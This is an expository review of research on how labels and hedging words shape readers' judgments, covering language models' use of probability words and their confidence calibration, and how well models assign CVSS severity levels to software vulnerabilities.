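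"Smashed" mainly describes how bad a crash was. *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* tests blame more directly. In the experiment, 999 people read one of three versions of a news article about a driver hitting a pedestrian. When the wording focused on the driver rather than the pedestrian, readers blamed the driver more and the pedestrian less. The wording also affected what punishment they thought appropriate. But the experiment cannot isolate the effect of a single fault label. The Bloustein School's *Research* describes it as meant to examine several reporting habits together, including sentences built around the victim and the use of "accident" for "crash".

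Doctors evidently think the word "error" matters. *Choosing your words carefully* surveyed 2,637 American and Canadian physicians, who each read about a serious medical error and chose what they would tell the patient. 42% would say explicitly that there had been an error, while 56% would mention the harmful event but not the error.

How patients react to the word "error" is less clear. Medical Xpress' *Patient perception is vital when reporting medical errors* (2009) describes an experiment in which volunteers watched videos of a physician disclosing a harmful event and accepting more or less responsibility for it. Viewers' beliefs about what the physician had said mattered more than the actual words, and a good impression did little to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. A Korean study, *Evaluating the expected effects of disclosure of patient safety incidents*, compared cases where the medical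 error was clear with cases where it was unclear, so the facts differed and not just the wording. When the error was clear, trust was lower and people expected about two and a half times as much compensation.

There is little evidence on whether readers respond differently to "error" and "concern", because none of these experiments presented the same finding with each word and compared what readers did next. "Error" probably provokes the stronger reaction, but any estimate of how much stronger would be a guess.

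### When the strong word is the accurate one

A milder label may mislead readers, so the naming experiments are not enough reason to choose the mildest one available. In *Labels, Language, and Other Strategies to Improve Communication*, a panel of women and health professionals considered 14 labels for ductal carcinoma in situ and did not agree to recommend any. One woman said that "abnormal cells" could give patients "a false sense of security". If she is right, the label misled some of the women in Omer's experiment who chose surveillance when the condition was called "abnormal cells".

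Readers can also have good reason to respond to a label. Holmes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people thought more highly of a basketball player who was "making 60%" of his free throws than of one who was "missing 40%". The two descriptions are equivalent, but people infer that a speaker who chooses "making" thinks the player is better than average. The effect disappeared among people who knew a lot about professional basketball. For everyone else, the speaker's opinion was useful evidence if the speaker knew the game.

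Varying the facts that readers receive, as well as the label, can help test whether the label's effect is warranted. Bell, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) did this in *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information*. They asked 1,340 men to imagine having a low-risk prostate condition and 1,435 women to imagine that their partner had it. Half of each group read only a description of the options. The other half also saw the chances of side effects and of the disease spreading. The table gives the percentage who preferred surgery or radiation to monitoring.

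| Label | Men, options only | Men, with risk figures | Women, options only | Women, with risk figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancer" | 16.5% | 12.5% | 27.4% | 17.1% |
| "Neoplasm" | 12.6% | 7.3% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| "Lesion" | 14.3% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 18.5% |

When women weren't given the risk figures, they were much more likely to prefer surgery or radiation for a "cancer" than for a "lesion". With the figures, that gap nearly disappeared, so the women had apparently been using the label to guess the risks. Men's answers are harder to explain. Even with the same risk figures, they preferred surgery or radiation about twice as often for a "lesion" as for a "neoplasm". Some of that difference may be chance, and Bell and colleagues suggest that some people took "lesion" as a euphemism for cancer. If the difference is real, at least one of the words led some men to a different decision than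 they would have made on the facts alone.

To test whether a label helps or misleads readers, researchers would need to know the right decision in each case. For example, they could collect 40 trial reports with mismatched patient counts, where the raw data show that 20 contain real errors and 20 have innocent explanations. One group of readers would see the raw data and decide whether to keep each trial in a pooled analysis. Other groups would see only the two mismatched numbers, with "discrepancy", "concern", "error" or no label, assigned at random. If "error" brought readers' decisions on the 20 real errors closer to those of the group that saw the raw data, its effect on those decisions would be warranted. The word would still be misleading for sound trials if it also made readers discard them.

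Researchers could measure how strongly each word influences readers by assigning labels at random. To learn whether a particular reviewer's labels help readers, they would have to repeat the experiment with the labels that reviewer chose.

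## Do language models use probability words as their readers do?

A model's "likely" can mislead readers if the model uses the word for a different probability than they do, or uses it regardless of its confidence in the answer. Researchers ask models what probability each word stands for. They check whether a word fits the model's confidence by asking the same question many times and seeing how often the answer changes.

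### The numbers models give

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open ones such as Mistral 7B, on eleven expressions ranging from "impossible" to "certain". For each expression, they asked ten times for a probability between 0 and 100, specifying that a higher number means a more likely event because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had gathered from 20 studies of people.

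Overall, the models' numbers were close to people's. The models put the words in the same order and matched people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the words in between, they tended to give higher numbers. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96, so the models' numbers are on average about 5 points higher per word. The difference is about 4 points for "probable" and "improbable", and between 1 and 2 for "very likely" and "very unlikely". These differences are small compared with those between individual readers.

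The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. However, 37% is at the low end for human groups. In the health studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, sample averages ranged from about 37% to 62%, so the models' 51% would be unremarkable for a group of people.

The paper's abstract reports "a systematic upward bias for negative expressions such as 'unlikely' and 'improbable,'" but the models' numbers were too high for positive words as well. The tests don't establish that the bias is worse for negative words. The extra shift for negative words averaged 2.1 points across the 19 models, with a median of 0.9, and chance alone would produce an average that large about one time in 20. When the models also had to explain their answers, the difference was no longer significant. Petridis and colleagues call it "suggestive rather than established",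 but the abstract doesn't convey that uncertainty.

Either kind of upward shift tends to make readers underestimate the probabilities a model reports. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 20% chance and a patient reads it as 15%, the patient will be a little too reassured when the word describes side effects and a little too gloomy when it describes recovery. This assumes that a model uses a word for the same probabilities it gives when asked to define it.

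Asking a model to define a probability word doesn't always work, either. When GPT-5.4 nano had to explain its number for "impossible", some answers were near zero, others were 50, and at least one was 90. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how likely the prompt's wording was to occur in ordinary text. When models had to explain their numbers, most gave answers that varied less from one attempt to the next, but the models disagreed more with one another. Several of the larger models became less consistent on "possible". Petridis and colleagues suggest that the explanations brought out the word's different meanings, which people also disagree about.

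### From a number to a word and back

A model could define every word sensibly and still choose the wrong word for a given number. To test for this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number and asked for a word to describe it, then asked in a separate query what number that word represents. If a model turns 80 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, the round-trip error is 5. They drew 30 numbers at random and repeated the round trip five times for each.

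For comparison, a model that ignored the starting number and always returned 50 would have an average error of 25, because the distance from 50 to a random number between 0 and 100 is spread evenly between 0 and 50. A model that returns only k different numbers has an average error of at least 25/k. The error is lowest when each number is in the middle of a band 100/k wide, and the distance from the middle of a band to a random point in it averages a quarter of the band's width.

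| Model | Numbers it came back with | Lowest possible error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

The large models did well. Four small ones did worse than a model that always answers 50, and for Mistral 7B the researchers could not detect any relation between the starting number and the final one. Larger models also seem to do better within a family, though each family has only a few models. A company that uses a cheap model to write thousands of reports can't assume that it uses "likely" as consistently as the flagship model does.

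A low round-trip error shows only that a model uses probability words consistently. A model that turned 95% into "likely" and "likely" back into 95% would have a perfect score and would still mislead almost all readers. The test also gives the model the probability, whereas a model reviewing a drug trial has to estimate one from the evidence before choosing a word.

In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) gave GPT-4 a list of 20 measurements from an unknown population, such as heights, and asked it to complete a sentence about whether the next one would fall in some range. In one question, 12 of the 20 heights were below 99, and the model had to choose whether the next height "is almost certainly", "is likely to be", "is maybe", "is unlikely to be" or "is almost certainly not" below 99. GPT-4 did much better than guessing but was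 far from consistent. Some of its high scores were misleading because it used the same phrase throughout a series of questions in which the probability rose. Its performance dropped steeply on a measure that gives no credit for this.

### Why studies disagree about how human-like models are

Tang and colleagues also asked models for the numbers behind 17 expressions, compared the answers with those of 123 people in an online survey, and reached a less reassuring conclusion than Petridis and colleagues. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12, and GPT-3.5 was generally closer to people even though GPT-4 is the more capable model. GPT-4's median was 15 points away from people's for "likely" and 10 points away for "probable" and "unlikely", but it matched exactly for "almost certain" and "about even". Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article from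 the researchers' university, gives the count as 13 of 17 in the version published in 2026, and says that GPT-4 often took "likely" to mean about four-fifths where people take it to mean about two-thirds.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) also tested GPT-4 and found it very human-like. They gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the person in the sentence thought it was. Each answer's score was the percentage of people who gave the same answer for that expression. Individual people averaged 17.6%, GPT-4 averaged 24.4%, and someone who always gave the most popular answer would have scored 27.6%. Seven of the ten models agreed with the crowd more than individual people did.

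The two findings about GPT-4 are compatible because they come from different tests. Tang and colleagues tested whether its answers differed from people's by more than chance would explain. Belem and colleagues tested whether it was closer to the typical answer than a single person is, which is much easier to pass because single people are often far from typical. GPT-4's "unlikely" can be 10 points off the typical reader's and still be closer than many human writers' would be. A large model is therefore about as good a match for an unknown reader as a human writer is, though readers differ so much that neither is a very good match.

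People and GPT-4 agree less about how vague the words are. In *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, 25 people and GPT-4 rated the ambiguity of 23 phrases. When GPT-4 rated two phrases 10 points apart, people's median ratings tended to differ by only about 5 points in a text about investments and 7 in one about medicine. The prompt's language also matters. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, and GPT-3.5's by 65, although the translation may be partly responsible.

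In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4o's "very likely" a value of 0.355, against 0.853 for people, and its "likely" a value of 0, against 0.655. They had GPT-4o answer science exam questions with hedges, checked which answers were correct, and used a program to find the value for each hedge that best predicted correctness. If ten answers contained "likely" and no other hedge, and seven were correct, the best-fitting value for "likely" would be about 0.7. Each value therefore reflects how often answers with that hedge were correct, compared with answers that contain other hedges. Because GPT-4o was not asked what the words mean, the value of 0 does not show that it takes "likely" to mean "impossible".

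There are further reasons not to take the 0 literally. The fitting used only 300 questions per dataset, so some hedges must have been rare. To steady the values for rare hedges, the program pulled the values of similar phrases towards each other. It judged similarity by shared runs of three characters, which makes "likely" more similar to "unlikely" than to "very likely". The published values also look rescaled. The lowest is exactly 0, the highest is exactly 1, and the rest are multiples of 1/31, as they would be if two-decimal values spanning a range of 0.31 had been stretched to fill the whole scale. If so, the 0 means only that "likely" had the lowest value of the hedges on the list.

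The order of the hedges is still odd, since answers with "I think" were right more often than answers with "very likely". A reader who trusted GPT-4o's "very likely" on these questions would probably have trusted it too much. However, when Duan and colleagues scored the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 with numbers from surveys of what people take them to mean, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the separation was 0.41 (guessing gives 0.5). The fitted values raised this to about 0.6.

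Where the studies overlap, they mostly agree that large models can define probability words roughly as people do. A model that can do this may still use the words on the wrong occasions.

### When the model has its own opinion

A model that reviews a report also has to read other people's hedges, and Belem and colleagues found that models' readings depend on whether the hedged statement is true. In a second set of questions, they used general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false, and again asked only how probable the speaker thought each statement was. Someone who says it is "likely" that a certain city is the capital of Peru expresses the same confidence whether or not the city is Lima. Yet the six models that agreed best with people gave numbers that were on average 7 points lower for false statements. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. People's answers also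 shifted with the truth of the statement, but far less.

The gap for nearly every model was between about 6 and 17 points on 400 more statements from school science questions. The gap also appeared in ordinary writing. In June 2024, ChatGPT was asked for a headline on a study that found it "probable" that humans are the main driver of climate change, and it wrote that scientists "conclude" this. For a text with the same structure, in which scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". Most people would prefer the cautious headline about vaccines, but both texts used the same word, and someone who reads only the headlines can't tell that ChatGPT introduced the difference.

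The same thing could happen in a review of the trial with 412 patients in the text and 421 in the table. Suppose a human referee writes that it is "possible" someone invented the data. A model that assesses the trial as sound might interpret this to mean that the referee is nearly sure nobody did, and summarise the comment accordingly. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues tested much newer models, but on single words without a statement to agree or disagree with, so their results don't show whether newer models still do this.

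### Does a hedge track internal confidence?

A model that uses probability words differently from its readers could still be informative if it used them consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was 90% sure, readers could learn that "perhaps" meant 90% sure. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests for this consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets of questions. The paper defines "marker internal confidence" as a model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it uses a particular hedge.

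The calculation starts with one sentence, such as "The author is likely Brent." The researchers put the same question to the model 20 more times. Another model then compares each new answer with the sentence and gives it 0 if the two are consistent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if it can't tell. The internal confidence in the sentence is

conf = 1 − (sum of the 20 scores) / 20

If 15 of the new answers are consistent, four contradict the sentence and one is unclear, the sum is 4.5 and the confidence is 1 − 4.5/20 = 0.775. The researchers repeat this for every sentence in the dataset that contains the hedge and take the average:

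marker internal confidence = (sum of conf over all sentences with the hedge) / (number of such sentences)

If two more "likely" sentences had internal confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, the marker internal confidence of "likely" would be the average of the three, (0.775 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.725. Internal confidence does not depend on accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 21 times has an internal confidence of 1.

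The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Hedge | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Hard short questions (SimpleQA) | Detecting false answers (HaluEval) | Science exams (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

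Qwen uses "probably" and "likely" interchangeably, as people do. But its confidence is far higher when it uses "possibly" on a science exam than when it uses "likely" about an obscure fact. A reader who learned from one kind of question how much confidence "likely" indicates would be badly wrong about another kind.

Liu and Cohan measured how accurately a hedge predicts a model's confidence. They averaged the model's confidence for each hedge over one batch of questions, then used that average to predict its confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. Depending on the model, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16 when the new questions came from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different one. The newer Gemini models did best when the dataset changed, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rising only from 0.08 to 0.12. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, which is larger than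 the difference between what people mean by "likely" and an even chance.

Part of this may come from the prompt's instructions to convey uncertainty by hedging and to provide only the hedged answer. Qwen wrote that it is "likely" that the gas in carbonated drinks is carbon dioxide, although its 20 further answers never contradicted this. Without such instructions, a model might have stated the fact without hedging, and "likely" would then have had a lower average on easy questions. The models also gave brief answers, with extended reasoning switched off where possible. They might hedge quite differently in a long report that they have reasoned about.

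### Do models at least rank their hedges consistently?

A reader might not need the exact numbers if "likely" always meant more confidence than "might". Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by internal confidence in every dataset and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Most models scored 0.68 or more, but this may overstate how consistently they order their hedges, because Liu and Cohan counted sentences without any hedge as one more kind of hedge. These sentences tend to come with high confidence whatever the task, so they can keep the correlation high even when the order of the other hedges varies widely between datasets.

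A small invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that in one task the order, from most to least confident, is no hedge, "likely", "probably", "might", and in another it is no hedge, "probably", "might", "likely". Across the two tasks the four ranks differ by 0, 2, 1 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 6, and the correlation is

1 − (6 × 6) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.4

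Without the unhedged sentences there are three ranks, the squares still add up to 6, and the correlation is

1 − (6 × 6) / (3 × (3² − 1)) = −0.5

When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences from the real data, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models. It fell from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5, from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. The median across the models fell from 0.77 to 0.39. Readers can therefore learn a fair amount from whether a model hedges at all, but much less from which hedge it chooses.

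Models still choose hedges with some consistency. In the full results for Qwen3-32B, "possibly" goes with less confidence than "likely" in all 11 datasets, though the order of closer words such as "likely" and "might" can reverse. Liu and Cohan also found that the larger models' hedges form several distinct levels, although the levels lie close together. A reader could reasonably rely on large differences between hedges in the same report, but not on small ones.

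### Hedges and accuracy

Readers usually care more about whether a model's answer is right than about whether the model would repeat it. A year earlier, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study, *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, which used accuracy instead of internal confidence and tested seven models on seven datasets. If a model uses "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 are correct, the hedge has a value of 80%.

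The pattern was much the same. When a hedge's value in one set of questions was used to predict accuracy in new questions, the average error was about 8 percentage points within the same dataset and about 18 in other datasets. The rank correlation between datasets averaged only 0.21. This study assigned values only to answers that contain a hedge, so the fair comparison is with Liu and Cohan's lower figures, which exclude unhedged sentences, rather than with their first figures, which are far higher than 0.21. The models also rarely used any hedge to signal real doubt. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a reasonably common hedge whose answers were right less than 10% of the time.

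Liu, Zong and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, and those numbers were off by about 17 points on average. So on familiar kinds of question, a hedge whose past accuracy was known was a better guide than the model's own percentage, but on unfamiliar kinds it was slightly worse for six of the seven models.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across 80 models, confidence inferred from the hedging in an answer was a better guide to correctness than either a stated number or the probabilities of the model's tokens. This more favourable result for words need not conflict with the other results, because a hedge can help to pick out the weaker answers within a single test even if the same hedge corresponds to a quite different accuracy in another.

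Calibration also shifts predictably with the difficulty of the task. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), current models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A reader who can tell that a question is hard therefore has reason to discount a confident answer to it. But readers often consult a model because they can't judge the question themselves.

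### How far users trust the wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions that most could not answer on their own, together with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The participants never saw the model's internal confidence, which the researchers measured from token probabilities instead of repeated answers.

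People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse than the model's own probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the explanations failed to convey some of the information in those probabilities. The size of the overestimate may not be typical, because the researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence from low to high, and the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. People who had mostly seen these models do better would have had some reason to expect higher accuracy.

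Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write each explanation in nine versions, combining three lengths with low, medium or high confidence expressed at the start. People responded to the expressed confidence, as one would hope, but they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This is worrying for AI-written reports, which tend to be long. A reader may take three paragraphs about the 412 and 421 patients as a sign of careful checking, when a single sentence with the relevant footnote would be better evidence.

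Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence gave a more encouraging result. When people saw tentative wording for low-confidence answers and confident wording for high-confidence ones, they overestimated accuracy less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers can evidently make good use of reliable hedges. But the researchers had measured the model's confidence and chosen the wording to fit it. A model that chooses its own hedges may match them to its confidence much less well, and readers can't tell from the text how well they match.

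## Do models assign severity levels consistently?

The severity level of a software vulnerability follows from a published formula, whereas a hedge such as "likely" has no official definition. If a model calls a flaw "critical" and an expert calls it "medium", researchers can use the formula to trace the disagreement to a particular judgment.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Companies often have more vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, and severity levels help them decide which to fix first. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) explains that the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored nearly every published vulnerability until April 2026. Its analysts couldn't keep up and now score only the high-priority ones, so companies have a strong incentive to let models score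 the rest.

### How a vulnerability gets its score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a rater chooses a value for each of eight metrics.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low, high |
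| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to take part, for example by opening a file | None, required |
| Scope | Whether the attack affects resources outside the security authority of the flawed component | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information the attacker can get | None, low, high |
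| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | None, low, high |
| Availability | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | None, low, high |

Each value stands for a fixed number. Suppose a flaw in a file server lets anyone on the internet overwrite its files, but not read them or shut the server down. The attack works over a network (0.85), has low complexity (0.77), and requires no privileges (0.85) and no help from a user (0.85), so

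exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

For confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), "none" counts as 0, "low" as 0.22 and "high" as 0.56. Here only integrity is high, and the scope is unchanged, so

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)) = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The sum is about 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. This flaw is therefore High, because CVSS rates a score of 0 as None, 0.1 to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical.

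Suppose a second rater thinks the attacker could also read all the files, and changes confidentiality from "none" to "high". The impact becomes 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 5.18, and the score rises to 9.1.

| Single change to the file-server rating | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.5 | High |
| Confidentiality from "none" to "high" | 9.1 | Critical |
| Scope from "unchanged" to "changed" | 8.6 | High |
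| Attack vector from "network" to "local" | 6.2 | Medium |

Two raters who choose the same eight values get the same level, but that doesn't show that the formula measures severity well. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) cites critics who say the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

### Eight models and 240 bug reports

Bug bounty programmes pay outside researchers who report flaws. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models to score 240 reports from one bug bounty platform, Huntr, using up to four kinds of prompt for each model. Huntr publishes the CVSS values that the software's vendor and the researcher agreed on. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and several small open models. The newest was DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025.

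GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model each assigned the agreed level to 49.58% of reports, the best result without extra training. Always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39.17% of reports, and a much simpler program that used word frequencies was right for 42.92%. One small model reached 56.25% after extra training on other bug reports, but this figure is probably too high because Feng and colleagues chose the model's training settings using the same 240 reports.

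Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports higher than the agreed score, and the worst overrated 91%. The 45% figure is weak evidence of bias, because even a score a tenth of a point too high counts as overrated, and a model whose errors were equally likely to be too high or too low would also overrate nearly half the reports. One combination underrated 47.9%, so its errors must have been almost evenly balanced.

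The results for mild flaws are better evidence that models exaggerate. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly labelled more than one of the 25 Low reports, and seven of the eight put more reports in High than belonged there. The word-frequency program also did badly, but it put most reports in Medium and never correctly identified a Critical one. So the difficulty of the task alone doesn't seem to explain why the models rated reports too high.

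Some mistakes were arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama model both chose values that give a score of 10.0 but answered 9.8, which is the score for the same values with an unchanged scope. Smaller models can be much worse at calculating the score. Dixit and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, on 2,000 short descriptions of vulnerabilities. The score it stated matched the score given by its own eight values only 3.4% of the time. When a program calculated the score from those values, the share of correct severity levels rose from 20.8% to 43.5%, although the scores were further from the official ones on average.

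### Where the extra severity comes from

Feng and colleagues examined models' reasoning about four reports to find out why models overrate flaws. They found that the models confused possible impact with actual impact and the size of an impact with its scope, and treated missing information as the worst case.

One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, much like the one in the file server. It gave the example that an attacker could plant a program that gives remote control of the machine. The agreed value for confidentiality was "none", because the flaw itself disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable answer chose "high". In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, overwriting files would let the attacker run code, which would expose data. This is a sensible account of what an attacker might do next, but a CVSS score should reflect the impact that the report substantiates.

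To test the confusion about scope, Feng and colleagues used an example from the CVSS specification, in which a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. The damage is enormous, but the scope is "unchanged" because the same security authority governs Word and the files it can reach. All eight models answered "changed". A newer model answered correctly, though it may have memorized the example.

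When a report left out a detail, models often flagged the gap and then rated the flaw higher. For instance, a report about a software library may not state whether the vulnerable function receives data from the internet or only from programs on the same machine. In the file-server example, the score would be 7.5 in the first case and 6.2 in the second. The higher rating can be justified, since the official CVSS user guide recommends assuming a "reasonable worst case" for library code.

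The explanations are plausible, but Feng and colleagues based them on very few cases and did not count how often each confusion occurred across the 240 reports.

### Why "low" is hard to justify

A rater can justify "high" by finding one plausible way to do serious harm, but to justify "low" the rater has to be satisfied that no such way exists. Feng and colleagues call a low score "a claim of absence", and a report rarely contains the evidence for such a claim, because researchers write about what they managed to break.

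The formula also makes a Low rating harder to reach. A flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network with no privileges, no special conditions and no help from a user scores at least 5.3, which is Medium, even if its impact is the smallest possible. If the attacker needs an ordinary login, the minimum is 4.3, still Medium. If the attacker needs administrator rights, it falls to 2.7, which is Low. A model that assumes that any unmentioned obstacle is absent will therefore almost never assign a Low rating, even if it judges the harm correctly.

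A model can also underuse a label because it is rare in the training data. Dixit and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on the database's past ratings, of which fewer than 2% were Low. The model got the level right for 69.9% of new vulnerabilities, but for only 11.4% of the Low ones. It also rated 7,568 vulnerabilities Critical, compared with 4,800 in the database.

### Rewriting the report

If the wording of a report misleads models, a better reporting form might help. Feng and colleagues designed one that separates what the attacker gains, what the researcher's demonstration showed, what the researcher claims could follow, and what remains unknown. They tried it on four reports with two current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

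One report described a website that let users change an account's email address without entering the password. Opus gave it a score of 6.1, reasoning that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the report never claimed. With the new form, Opus gave it 4.2. Both scores are Medium, so a reader who saw only the level would notice no change. For two of the other reports, the form changed Opus's level from Critical to High.

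Whether 4.2 is an improvement depends on which reference score is used. The National Vulnerability Database scored this flaw 3.5, so the form brought Opus much closer to that score. But the vendor and the researcher had agreed on 8.1, apparently because they did count the takeover, and 6.1 was closer to that.

The form can also bias the scores. An earlier version stated that the researcher had not claimed a takeover, and Opus gave the flaw 2.4, which is Low. On another report, Haiku considered only the file that the demonstration had created and gave 4.0, while Opus gave 7.5. The form also led Haiku to mark 26 metrics as undetermined across the four reports, up from 10, but the form could not supply the missing facts. A model filled in the forms, so the trial doesn't show how they would work if researchers did, especially researchers who are paid more for a severe flaw.

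### Experts disagree too

For three of the four reports, Huntr and the National Vulnerability Database gave different scores, so a model's rating can differ from the answer key without being wrong. One flaw was scored 9.4 and 9.8, both Critical. Another was scored 9.3 and 8.8, which made it Critical in one source and High in the other. The flaw with the email address was High in one and Low in the other.

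To study how human raters disagree, Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four vulnerabilities each, from a set of eight. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on the scope of each of five common vulnerabilities. With that split, two raters picked at random would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed the level of at least one. Of the 118 individual ratings, 67 (57%) stayed at the same level. Wunder and colleagues had deliberately chosen metrics and vulnerabilities that experts argue about, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary cases. In an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which used mostly random vulnerabilities and an older version of CVSS, 38% of human ratings were at a different level from the database's.

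People can agree on a rule and still not apply it. About 30% of the participants had never read the CVSS documentation. Those who consulted it while rating did better, but years of experience made no difference. One participant admitted to choosing a false value for the attack vector because the correct value gave a score that seemed too high. Readers who see only the final score can't tell that the rater chose the inputs to fit a judgment already made.

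The models' 50% is therefore less damning than it looks, since perfect agreement with these labels is unrealistic. But human disagreement doesn't explain why the models almost never recognised the Low reports. If people had only disagreed about borderline cases, at least some of the models' errors on those reports should have gone the other way.

### Newer models

Recent models do better, but they still tend to exaggerate severity. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 31,000 short descriptions of vulnerabilities, and GPT-5 did best. Feng and colleagues put GPT-5's accuracy at about 79% per metric. Many scores can still be wrong at that rate, because all eight values have to be right. In a sample of 2,000 vulnerabilities, the trained Phi model chose 87.5% of individual values correctly but got all eight right for only 48% of the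 vulnerabilities.

The largest comparison with current models comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It uses them, including Claude Mythos Preview, to find vulnerabilities in open-source software, and outside security firms check the findings. On a dashboard dated November 2, Anthropic (2026) compares the severity levels that Claude and the firms assigned to 1,868 findings.

| Claude's level | Firms: Critical | Firms: High | Firms: Medium | Firms: Low |
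|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms agreed on 88% of the findings, compared with the 65% that Claude would have matched by always answering "High". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.78. Claude also gave a Low rating to 27 of the 55 findings that the firms called Low, far more than the older models managed on the bug bounty reports. Where they disagreed, Claude rated 169 findings higher than the firms did and 56 lower. The firms kept only 170 of its 302 "critical" ratings, so a team that started with the flaws Claude called critical would have spent nearly half its effort on less urgent ones.

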